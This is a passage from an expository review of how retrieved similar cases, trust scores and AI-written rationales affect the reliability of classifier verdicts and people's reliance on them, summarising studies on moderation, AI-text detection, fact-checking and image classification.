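| Credit-card default, random forest | 68.89% | 59.68% | 69.27% |

On the letters, the trust score was far better than the confidence of logistic regression but worse than that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. This is probably because logistic regression can only separate classes with straight boundaries, so it leaves much of the information in its training data unused, and neighbours recover some of it. Even neighbours from the classifier's own training data can therefore be new evidence if the classifier has used those data badly. By the same reasoning, the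 peer-review panel is more likely to help the logistic classifier than XGBoost.

The combination beat confidence in all four rows, including the three where the trust score alone was worse. This result is more useful to a decision-maker than a comparison between the two scores, because a person reading a panel has both. Some of the gain could have come from learning to use the classifier's output better, so Xiong and colleagues trained one version on that output alone and another on the neighbours alone. The full combination beat both on all seven tabular datasets they tried. On credit-card defaults, though, the gain over a random forest's confidence was less than half a percentage point.

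### Neighbours that record the classifier's mistakes

Weerts and colleagues, who built the fraud display, object that a trust score doesn't show how it was derived. An analyst can't compare a single number with what they know about fraud, and a novice will find a score with no upper limit hard to interpret. Their display shows the past transactions themselves, so if many of the ones most similar to a new alert were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

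They tried several ways of measuring how alike two transactions are. One compared the transactions' features, such as the amount. Another compared their SHAP values, which divide a classifier's score among the features that contributed to it. Two transactions may be identical except that one is just over $10,000, and a classifier with a rule about that amount may score them quite differently. Searching by SHAP values retrieves transactions that the classifier scored for similar reasons.

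This search by SHAP values did best on three of the four datasets, including the bank's, even though it depends on the classifier more than any other search tested. That seems to contradict the ranking of designs above, but the labels on past transactions record whether they turned out to be fraud, whatever the classifier predicted. If the classifier has repeatedly flagged some harmless pattern as fraud, the search will find those earlier mistakes. The share of fraud among the neighbours then estimates how often the classifier is right when it scores a transaction for these reasons, which is close to the probability the analyst wants.

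On every dataset, a simulated analyst who gave closer transactions more weight did better than one who only counted the labels. Adult was the only dataset where neighbours did worse on average than the classifier's confidence, and there they beat it only within a narrow range of $k$.

A display of a classifier's past mistakes can make it look too reliable if the index consists of training data, because a classifier is usually right about cases it trained on. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) avoids this problem by using random forests. Each tree in the forest trains on only a sample of the cases, so the trees that did not train on a case can classify it as if it were new. The method then scores a prediction by how often these trees were wrong about nearby cases.

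Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, includes the classifier's record in its confidence. The method goes through the nearest training cases in order and counts how many in a row have the predicted class and were classified correctly. It stops at the first exception. With this count $q$, a distance measure $d$ that falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest case gets further away, and the classifier's raw score $z_i$ for each class, the confidence in class $i$ is

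$$\frac{(2+q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{d z_c}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, the raw scores differ by 1 and $d$ is 1. If the nearest neighbour does not match, $q$ is 0 and the confidence is 67 per cent. A run of eight matching cases raises it to 91 per cent. If the nearest case is further away than any in the calibration data, $d$ is 0 and the confidence is 50 per cent, whatever the neighbours' labels are. Schmaltz reports that this approach is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than existing ways of adjusting confidence. The distances come from a compressed version of the classifier's own embeddings, so a mistake in the embedding can still produce a long run of wrong neighbours.

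### The table an auditor needs

To test whether a panel corroborates the classifier's verdicts, an auditor has to count how often the neighbours agree with right verdicts and how often they agree with wrong ones. These counts are unknown for the logistic classifier's 788 flags in the peer-review test set, so the two right-hand columns of the table below show hypothetical counts. One column assumes that the classifier and the neighbours make independent errors, and the other assumes that the neighbours agree equally often whether the verdict is right or wrong.

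| | Flags | AI neighbour, errors independent | AI neighbour, equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 577 | 519 (90%) | 519 (90%) |
| Verdict wrong | 211 | 19 (9%) | 190 (90%) |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | | 10 | 1 |

The likelihood ratio of agreement is the percentage in the first row divided by the percentage in the second. The ratio for disagreement is calculated the same way from the remaining cases. Here it would be 0.11 if errors were independent and 1 if agreement were equally common in both rows. The auditor needs a separate table for "human" verdicts, because neighbours may be good at exposing false flags but bad at exposing missed AI reviews. The cases should be new to the classifier and similar to those the system will handle in use.

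The 211 false flags are enough for a useful estimate of how often neighbours agree with a false flag. If 19 had AI-labelled neighbours, the 95 per cent interval for that rate would be roughly 6 to 14 per cent. For XGBoost, the auditor could use cross-validation, training the classifier several times and leaving out a different part of the corpus each time, so that every review is tested once. At the published error rate, this would produce about 13 false flags from all 7,772 reviews. Thirteen is still few, but if all of them had human-labelled neighbours, the auditor could conclude that neighbours probably disagree with at least three-quarters of XGBoost's false flags.

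If the screen also shows the classifier's score, the auditor also has to split the table into high and low scores. Suppose 100 flags have high scores and 90 of them are right, while another 100 have low scores and 40 are right. Neighbours agree with 90 per cent of the high-scoring flags and 50 per cent of the low-scoring ones, whether the flag is right or wrong. In the combined table, they agree with 78 per cent of right flags and 56 per cent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Among flags with similar scores, the ratio is 1, so an editor who has read the score would learn nothing from these neighbours.

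## When a language model reads the retrieved material and writes the argument

An auditor of any system can count how often the retrieved cases agree with its verdict when the verdict is right and when it is wrong. But if a language model read those cases before giving its verdict, a display that presents them as further support counts the same evidence twice.

### How neighbours enter the verdict

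An early example comes from content moderation. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a system they built at Meta to screen the requests that people type into AI image generators. Its index holds about 7,000 past requests, each with the label "safe" or "unsafe" and a short explanation of that label. A new request goes through three steps:

1. The system embeds the request and retrieves the two nearest safe requests and the two nearest unsafe ones.
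2. It puts the new request and these four neighbours, with their labels and explanations, into a language model's prompt.
3. The model gives its verdict as the first word of its answer.

If a moderator then sees the two unsafe neighbours beside the verdict "unsafe", they are looking at material that helped to produce it.

To test how closely the model followed the labels, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the index and removed the explanations. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49 per cent of the safe requests, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29 per cent of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the model's earlier safety training, which had taught it to recognise unsafe content without help. The model may also have favoured "unsafe" when the examples contradicted its training, since it called 93 per cent of all requests unsafe with the reversed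 index.

This helps a moderation team respond to new kinds of harmful request, because the team can add examples to the index and change the verdicts within minutes or hours, without retraining the model. On requests from an unfamiliar source, adding examples from that source raised the system's score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect. But the neighbours provide less corroboration for a verdict that depends more heavily on them.

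A made-up example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose half of all reviews are AI-written, a language model that reads only the review is right 80 per cent of the time, the nearest neighbour has the right label 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the model sometimes copies the neighbour's label and otherwise relies on its own reading. The table shows how often the verdict "AI-written" is right.

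| Model copies the neighbour | Verdict alone | Verdict with a matching neighbour | Estimate of a reader who counts the neighbour in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| Half the time | 85% | 93% | 98% |
| Always | 90% | 90% | 99% |

Copying makes the verdict more accurate, because the neighbour is more reliable than the model. But if the model always copies, the likelihood ratio of a match falls from 9 to only 1, while a reader who doesn't know about the copying becomes more confident. If the model copies half the time, a mismatch is still worth noticing. It occurs only when the model relied on its own reading, and a verdict that doesn't match the neighbour is right only 31 per cent of the time.

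### How much of the verdict is a neighbour vote

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how much language models take from retrieved neighbours. They had models sort three kinds of political text: sentences from party manifestos, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and news reports of protests in the United States. The prompt defined the categories and, in some tests, also included the 8 to 20 nearest labelled texts. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues took a simple vote among the same neighbours' labels, without a language model.

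The table shows results for the small Mistral-7B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The scores are weighted F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses texts that belong to a category or includes texts that don't.

| Texts and model | Definitions only | Definitions and neighbours | Neighbour vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Manifestos, Llama | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
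| Political violence, Mistral | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Political violence, Llama | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.760 |

For Mistral, the vote achieved 75 per cent of the improvement on manifestos and 93 per cent on political violence. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the neighbours' labels explain most of the gain, but they give these percentages only for Mistral. The same calculation for Llama, the larger model, yields 35 and 55 per cent, so the conclusion is weaker for that model. On the protest reports, neighbours helped too little for the calculation to mean much.

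The language models were most useful when the neighbours disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where support for the two leading labels was closest, Llama was right 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for the vote. When all the neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8 per cent of the time, Llama 89.2 per cent and Mistral 83.1 per cent. The vote also did at least as well as either model on unanimous cases in the other two kinds of text. The models were therefore no more accurate than a count of the labels in the cases where an evidence panel looks most convincing because every label matches the verdict.

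A similar score doesn't prove that a model is following the labels, so Mishra and colleagues also swapped two of them, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and kept the retrieved texts in the same order. They then counted how many of the texts that a model had previously put in either category moved to the other.

| Labels swapped | Model | Neighbours only | Neighbours and correct definitions |
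|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination and terrorism | Mistral | 70% | 65% |
| Assassination and terrorism | Llama | 89% | 79% |
| Support for welfare and for the environment | Mistral | 45% | 26% |
| Support for welfare and for the environment | Llama | 71% | 9% |

Correct definitions nearly cancelled the effect of the wrong labels for welfare and the environment, but hardly reduced it for assassination and terrorism. This may be because the first two topics are easy to tell apart, while an assassination can also be an act of terrorism. If so, a model is most likely to follow wrong labels in borderline cases, where people also need the most help.

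One prompt shows how surface similarity can influence a verdict this way. The sentence to be classified came from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and called for everyone to benefit as the economy improved. All eight neighbours mentioned the party by name, and they had six different labels among them. Only the fourth had the right label, "market regulation". Mistral answered "economic growth", the nearest neighbour's label. When Mishra and colleagues excluded sentences from the same manifesto as the query, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, losing almost half of the improvement the neighbours had brought.

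Both models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones may rely more on their own reading. A builder can avoid the problem by asking the model for a verdict before showing it any neighbours, and keeping that verdict on record so that the neighbours can contradict it. A second verdict, made after the model reads the neighbours, may well be more accurate, but the panel should not present them as additional support for it.

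### Why a fluent rationale is not a check

A language model can also write a rationale, a few sentences that argue from the evidence to the verdict. A reader may take a coherent rationale as a sign that somebody has checked the verdict, but this is justified only if wrong verdicts tend to come with visibly worse rationales.

In Class-RAG, the rationale could not have served as a check, because the model learned to write it after the verdict. To make the training examples, Chen and colleagues gave a larger model the correct label and asked it to explain that label using the four neighbours. In use, the system stops after the first word and writes no rationale.

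*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order: it is a detector of AI-written text that writes its rationale before its verdict. It retrieves nothing, so its rationales refer only to the text being judged. It learned first from about 20,000 GPT-5 rationales that had led to the right verdict, then from further texts, with a reward for right verdicts. It classified 95.3 per cent of 9,600 test texts correctly.

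The label in READER's rationale matched its verdict in every example that Su and colleagues evaluated. They also trained a simple classifier to guess the verdict from the rationale, after removing words such as "AI" and "human".

| READER's verdict | Verdict recovered from full rationale | Verdict recovered with label words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99.97% | 99.87% |
| Wrong | 98.90% | 97.80% |

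This shows that the rationales match the verdicts, and Su and colleagues present it as evidence that the rationales are more than decoration. But the rationales match wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones (97.80 against 99.87 per cent). A matching rationale therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which raises the probability that the verdict is right from 95.3 to 95.4 per cent.

The verdict may not depend much on the rationale either. When Su and colleagues asked the finished detector for a verdict without a rationale, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to 94.3 per cent.

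Their examples also show that the same feature can support opposite verdicts. One is a short human-written story about a man called Dallas who takes a holiday in Florida. READER correctly classed it as human-written and GPT-5.2 classed it as AI-written, but both gave its very simple sentences as a reason.

A correct verdict can also come with a false reason. READER correctly identified a short cat-food review as AI-written, but one reason it gave was that the review praised the food's taste while emphasising convenience. The review mentions neither. It says that the food suits a cat with allergies and that both of the owner's cats are healthy. Someone could catch this mistake by comparing the rationale with the review, since both are on the same screen. A similar mistake about retrieved neighbours would be harder to catch if the panel shows only their first 200 characters.

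Su and colleagues did not test rationales about neighbours, which may behave differently from READER's. But a model that has read five neighbours can nearly always find some resemblance to mention, whichever verdict it has reached. An auditor could test this by asking the model to argue for the opposite verdict and checking whether readers can tell the two rationales apart.

### Passages about this case and facts about other cases

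Much of the research on retrieved evidence concerns passages of text rather than labelled cases. The two support a verdict in different ways, even though they can look alike on a screen.

Suppose a fact-checker is assessing the claim that coffee stunts growth. A search might return a passage from a medical review that found no effect of coffee on height. This passage bears directly on the claim, so the fact-checker can consider whether the source is reliable and whether the passage refutes the claim. The search might instead return an older claim, that tea stunts growth, with the label "false". That label bears on coffee only if claims of this kind tend to be false together, and the fact-checker can't find out whether they do by reading the tea claim more carefully.

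For many decisions, no such passage exists. A journal editor would have direct evidence that a reviewer used an AI if the review still contained part of the AI's reply to the reviewer, but reviews usually don't. No document states whether a mole is cancerous until somebody does a biopsy. Labelled cases are most tempting when direct evidence is missing, which is also when the reader is least likely to discover that they are misleading.

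The passages a model quotes also need checking, even when its verdict is right. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, asked language models to judge whether contracts supported or contradicted certain statements and to quote the relevant passages. GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 80.8 per cent of the time and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, 74.7 per cent. Both models scored 0.493 out of 1 for how well their quotations overlapped with the passages that human annotators had marked. After Nayakanti and colleagues trained the smaller model on correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent, but only 72.9 per cent of the passages it cited appeared word for word in the contract. Some of the others may have been slightly altered quotations. A program can search the contract for each quotation and flag those it can't find, but no equally simple program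 can check whether a neighbour is relevant.

### What people do with passages

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use documents alongside an AI's verdict. Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The verdict was correct for half of the claims, and the AI's certainty was high for half and low for half. Participants had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

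Participants used the verdict 73.44 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.70 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used it. When asked what they based their decisions on, they named the documents most often, in 67.8 per cent of decisions.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. Many participants seem to have relied on the explanation instead of doing some of the reading. They didn't make noticeably worse decisions, but these explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and there were only two documents to check.

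Warren and colleagues believe that access to the documents helped people judge the AI's verdicts. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did include such a comparison. They built an AI system that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and judges whether a sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual human raters. The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so the researchers gave human raters the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 per cent or less. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output.

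Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations did best overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. No other kind of help improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

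Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A bare list of search results neither helped nor harmed, which suggests that the selected quotations caused the gains and losses.

In a later round, the quotations no longer helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate than giving them no help. By then the pool of raters had gained practice, and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7 per cent.

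Labelled neighbours probably won't work as well as Jain and colleagues' quotations did at first. The quotations came without a verdict, so raters had to draw their own conclusions. A neighbour's label uses the same words as the verdict. Three neighbours labelled "AI-generated" under the verdict "AI-generated" therefore look more like the displays that included the AI's judgement, which misled raters when the AI was wrong. Removing the labels wouldn't solve the problem, because most editors couldn't tell who wrote an unlabelled review.

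Mistakes also affect the two kinds of evidence differently. The AI could draw the wrong conclusion from a sound quotation, and a careful rater could still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be why the quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong. An editor can't correct a mistake this way from a neighbour that matches only in topic, because the neighbour's label can be correct but irrelevant.

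### Supporting and refuting passages in separate sets

Searching only for support can hide evidence against a claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) proposes a method that returns one set of supporting passages and another of refuting ones. One example is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives the figure as 40,625, which supports the claim, while another version of the same paragraph gives 40,627, which refutes it.

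The method starts with a model that estimates the probability $p^+$ that a passage supports a claim and the probability $p^-$ that it contradicts the claim. It then uses $n$ past claims whose supporting passages are known. For each of these claims, it takes the supporting passage with the highest $p^+$ and records $1-p^+$. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

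$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as a threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of failure. With 999 past claims and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 900th value. For a new claim, every retrieved passage whose $1-p^+$ is at or below the threshold goes into the supporting set. The method builds the refuting set in the same way from $p^-$, with its own threshold.

If at least one retrieved passage supports the claim, the supporting set will contain such a passage with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee requires the new claim to come from the same population as the past claims. It holds even if the scoring model is poor, because a poor model leads to a looser threshold and larger sets.

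On VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with different versions of Wikipedia paragraphs, Jenkins and Cardei aimed for each set to contain at least one passage of the right kind 90 per cent of the time. The supporting sets did so 92.1 per cent of the time and the refuting sets 92.9 per cent. The supporting sets had 3.26 passages on average, and fewer than half of those supported the claim, so a reader would still have to sort through them. With a weaker scoring model, the supporting sets averaged 6.71 passages. On FEVER, another fact-checking collection, the two rates were 83.3 and 81.5 per cent, below the target. Jenkins and Cardei think the rates fell short because the claims used to set the threshold differed too much from the test claims.

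The guarantee does not cover the verdict, which depends on whether the strongest supporting passage outscores the strongest refuting one. It also does not cover searches that find no relevant passage. In a small trial with a live search, a language model's answers yielded 194 separate claims, many of them remarks about missing information. For 142 of these, the search found neither supporting nor refuting passages. The method should have given no verdict on any of those claims, but it gave one for all 142.

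Labelled cases would still be weaker evidence than passages if they were shown in separate sets for and against a claim. A human-written review that resembles the suspect review doesn't refute the claim that an AI wrote the suspect one, even if the screen lists it as opposing evidence.

Jenkins and Cardei did not test their sets on people. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which another group of raters saw two complete AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, each with its own quotations. These raters did no better than unassisted raters when the AI's own verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. They were significantly less accurate overall than raters who saw one set of quotations and no argument.

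## Experiments with lay users shown similar examples

Several experiments since 2021 have shown people a classifier's verdict beside similar past examples and recorded whether they accepted the verdict. The examples helped people catch wrong verdicts in some experiments and led them to catch fewer in others. Examples may help when they can contradict the verdict and mislead when the system selects them to agree with it, but this explains only some of the results.

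### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures are the share of wrong verdicts people accept (overreliance) and the share of right verdicts they reject (underreliance). Both are needed to judge a display, because someone who accepts every verdict shows no underreliance.

Neither measure shows whether the verdict changed anyone's mind. Someone who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before the verdict appears and another one afterwards. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, do this and report two measures:

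$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after a right verdict}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by a right verdict}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite a wrong verdict}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by a wrong verdict}}$$

Suppose someone misidentifies ten birds that the classifier gets right, then switches to the right answer for four of them. Their relative AI reliance is 40 per cent. If they also correctly identify five birds that the classifier gets wrong, and keep their answer for four of them, their relative self-reliance is 80 per cent. Someone who always knew when to follow the classifier's advice would score 100 per cent on both.

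Casolin and colleagues calculate these figures for each participant and then average them. A participant with no cases of the relevant kind is scored as 50 per cent. Pooling all the cases would give weak participants more influence on the first measure, since they make more wrong first decisions, and strong participants more influence on the second. Both measures leave out cases where the first decision and the verdict are both wrong, even though a good panel might also help in those cases.

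Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tested how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. Ten used the simple rates, ten used before-and-after measures like the two above, and two used odds ratios. Adding explanations or other aids to the AI's advice improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

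### Examples chosen from the predicted class

The patch-matching method that recognised the ibex against the sky came with a large human experiment. For the bird part, Nguyen and colleagues recruited about 60 lay people online for each type of display. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the classifier's prediction and confidence, and answered yes or no to whether each prediction was right. Half of the predictions were wrong.

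One group saw no neighbours. A second saw up to five of the nearest labelled photographs. A third saw the five photographs that ranked highest after patch matching, with boxes around the matching patches. The second and third groups saw only photographs of the predicted species.

| Display | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 41.22% | 89.87% | 65.50% |
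| Nearest photographs | 33.22% | 96.3% | 64.75% |
| Photographs with matched patches | 53.45% | 85.99% | 69.72% |

The figure of 96.3 per cent follows from the other two in its row, since half of the verdicts were correct. The nearest photographs made people worse at catching mistakes, but they also made people accept more of the correct verdicts, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

They would not cancel out in normal use, where most verdicts are right. Suppose a classifier identifies 850 of 1,000 birds correctly, and people accept and reject its verdicts at the same rates as in the experiment. The table shows how many errors people would make.

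| Display | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 88 | 86 | 174 |
| Nearest photographs | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| Photographs with matched patches | 70 | 119 | 189 |

Someone who accepted every verdict would make 150 errors, so only the group with the nearest photographs would make fewer. The matched patches would still be the best choice if accepting a wrong verdict did much more harm than rejecting a right one. These totals are only a rough guide, because people might behave differently if they came across fewer mistakes.

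*PCNN*, a later paper also by Nguyen and colleagues, overstates how often the nearest photographs misled users. It says in its introduction that examples from the predicted class fooled users of the bird display into accepting wrong verdicts 81.5 per cent of the time. In the table it cites, 81.53 per cent is the share of all verdicts, right and wrong, that this group accepted. The group accepted 66.8 per cent of the wrong verdicts.

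The experiment does not isolate the effect of the display, because each display came with its own classifier and the groups therefore saw different photographs and different mistakes. The confidence score was also the classifier's own probability for the group without neighbours, but the share of 20 neighbours that voted for the predicted species for the other two. Every group, including the one without neighbours, saw six pictures of the predicted species before each judgement. The experiment therefore compares the nearest photographs with typical ones, and does not test how people judge without any examples.

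Another group saw photographs selected by the same patch-matching method, but without the boxes. Their overall results imply that they rejected about 39 per cent of wrong verdicts, much closer to the 33 per cent for the group shown the nearest photographs than to the 53 per cent for the group shown boxes. The boxes therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became less confident in a verdict when they saw that some matches lay on background or uninformative patches. If so, the boxes revealed surface similarity that was hard to see in the photographs alone.

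### When people can see the mismatch

An earlier experiment used the same kind of selection and found that it helped. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested 320 lay users on two tasks, one with ImageNet's varied objects and animals and one with 120 dog breeds. Some participants saw three nearest neighbours, all from the predicted class. Others saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the prediction. Every group judged predictions from the same classifier on the same pool of images, so the comparison is cleaner than in the bird experiment.

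Only a third of the classifier's verdicts were right. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes the researchers caused by altering images very slightly to fool it.

| Display | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
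| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

People shown neighbours did significantly better on everyday objects and animals than people shown GradCAM heatmaps, but significantly worse on dog breeds than people shown only the verdict and its confidence.

The likely reason is that participants could already tell some classes apart but not others. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, all three neighbours were labelled as lorikeets, but they had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so anyone could see that it was a different bird. When the classifier confused two breeds of dog, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most lay people couldn't tell the breeds apart.

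Even on dogs, the harm came from the altered images. When Nguyen and colleagues left these out and weighted the rest by how often each kind of image occurs in practice, people shown neighbours were right 82.88 per cent of the time, more often than any other group and slightly more often than an automatic rule that accepted every verdict above a certain confidence (81.14 per cent). The result for birds was similar. Seeing neighbours from the predicted class makes people more likely to say yes, which is usually correct when the classifier is good.

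The bird experiment also included ImageNet pictures. On these, the group shown nearest neighbours did worse than the group without them (75.76 against 81.56 per cent). This contradicts the 2021 result, but the groups again saw different images and classifiers, so the earlier finding deserves more weight.

Casolin and colleagues also studied bird identification, comparing participants' answers before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. The 274 participants included online workers and psychology students. Each named the species in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture for every species, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for 7 of the 12. Some participants also saw the two nearest training photographs, without labels. For 10 of the 12 birds, both photographs showed the species the AI had suggested. Others saw feature highlights,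 which mark the parts of the picture that contributed to the suggestion, or both explanations together.

| Display | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Feature highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Two nearest photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

For their main comparisons, Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw photographs. These participants adopted correct suggestions more often than those shown feature highlights, by 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points (99% confidence interval). They also kept their own correct answers less often than participants who saw only the suggestion, by 1.0 to 24.6 points (95% confidence interval). Both ranges are wide, partly because each participant supplied only about three cases for each measure.

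As in the 2022 experiment with birds, the photographs made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy was about the same with or without the photographs. The differences in reliance appeared only among participants who were already good at the task, perhaps because they started with more correct answers that they could abandon.

In a second part, participants had to guess what the AI would suggest for a new photograph, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had suggested, people shown photographs guessed the suggestion about 34 percentage points more often than people shown feature highlights. They could tell which species the AI would suggest, but this hadn't helped them, or others shown photographs, to reject its mistakes in the first part.

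### Examples that can disagree

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed participants a panel with the two nearest cases from the whole training set, whatever their class, along with each case's true label and the label the AI had predicted. Participants could therefore see whether similar people had turned out differently and whether the AI had been wrong about them, either of which could be a reason to doubt the AI's verdict.

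The experiment had only 26 participants. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They were lay people at these tasks, but most had technical backgrounds, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 while thinking aloud, this time seeing the AI's verdict with similar examples for 8 cases and with feature highlights for the other 8. The AI judged 10 of the 16 cases correctly.

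| Task | Alone | With feature highlights | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People did better with neighbours than they had alone, and better than the AI. With so few participants, the improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only borderline for income (p = 0.07). They can't have done this just by copying the nearest neighbour's label, which would have scored 63 per cent on income and 60 per cent on professions.

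In the published counts, the gain came entirely from cases where the AI was wrong. Over both tasks, participants answered correctly in 114 of the 130 cases where the AI was right, with each kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly in 34 of 78 cases with neighbours and 16 of 78 with feature highlights. They had been right on 38 of those 78 neighbour cases when working alone, before they saw the neighbours, so the neighbours mostly kept them from being misled.

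Chen and colleagues noticed that participants became suspicious when the AI had misclassified both neighbours. Their combined counts for the two tasks show how informative this was.

| The AI's record on the two neighbours | When its verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong | Wrong verdicts where people answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| Right about one | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
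| Wrong about both | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

A panel with two mistakes never appeared beside a right verdict, and such a panel nearly always led people to the right answer. A panel with no mistakes appeared beside 72 per cent of right verdicts and 42 per cent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.7, so it raised the probability that the verdict was right from 62.5 to 74 per cent. These neighbours corroborated the verdict only modestly, and participants who saw them missed most of the wrong verdicts.

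In the 55 cases where the AI was wrong but had not misclassified both neighbours, participants were right 23 times alone and 14 times with the panel. In the 23 cases where it was wrong and had misclassified both, they were right 15 times alone and 20 times with the panel. The panel therefore seems to have misled people when it looked reassuring and helped them when it showed the AI's mistakes. But these warnings were not randomly assigned, and the cases that had them were easier to begin with, so the contrast may overstate the effect of the warning itself.

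This result is the opposite of what Casolin and colleagues found. Across both tasks in the income and profession experiment, relative self-reliance was 63 per cent with neighbours and 42 per cent with feature highlights, while relative AI reliance was 62 per cent with neighbours and 71 per cent with feature highlights. With neighbours, participants were more willing to keep their own correct answers than with feature highlights, and less willing to adopt the AI's correct answers.

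The neighbours also helped in cases that neither measure covers. When a participant's first answer and the AI's verdict were both wrong, the participant found the right answer in 10 of 40 cases with neighbours, compared with 3 of 47 with feature highlights. Some participants learned something new from the neighbours. For example, one realised from a similar biography that an organisation had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

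Eleven participants preferred the feature highlights and ten preferred the neighbours, though seven of the eleven had done better with neighbours. Thinking aloud may have made people study the panel more carefully than they would at work.

### When neighbours make people worse

Showing people neighbours that can come from either class does not always help them. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to say whether each of a set of photographs, mostly of sport, was about baseball, and then to predict whether an image classifier would call it baseball. One group saw only the photograph, while the other also saw its four nearest neighbours in two of the three rounds. The system picked the neighbours from all the images, and the researchers chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

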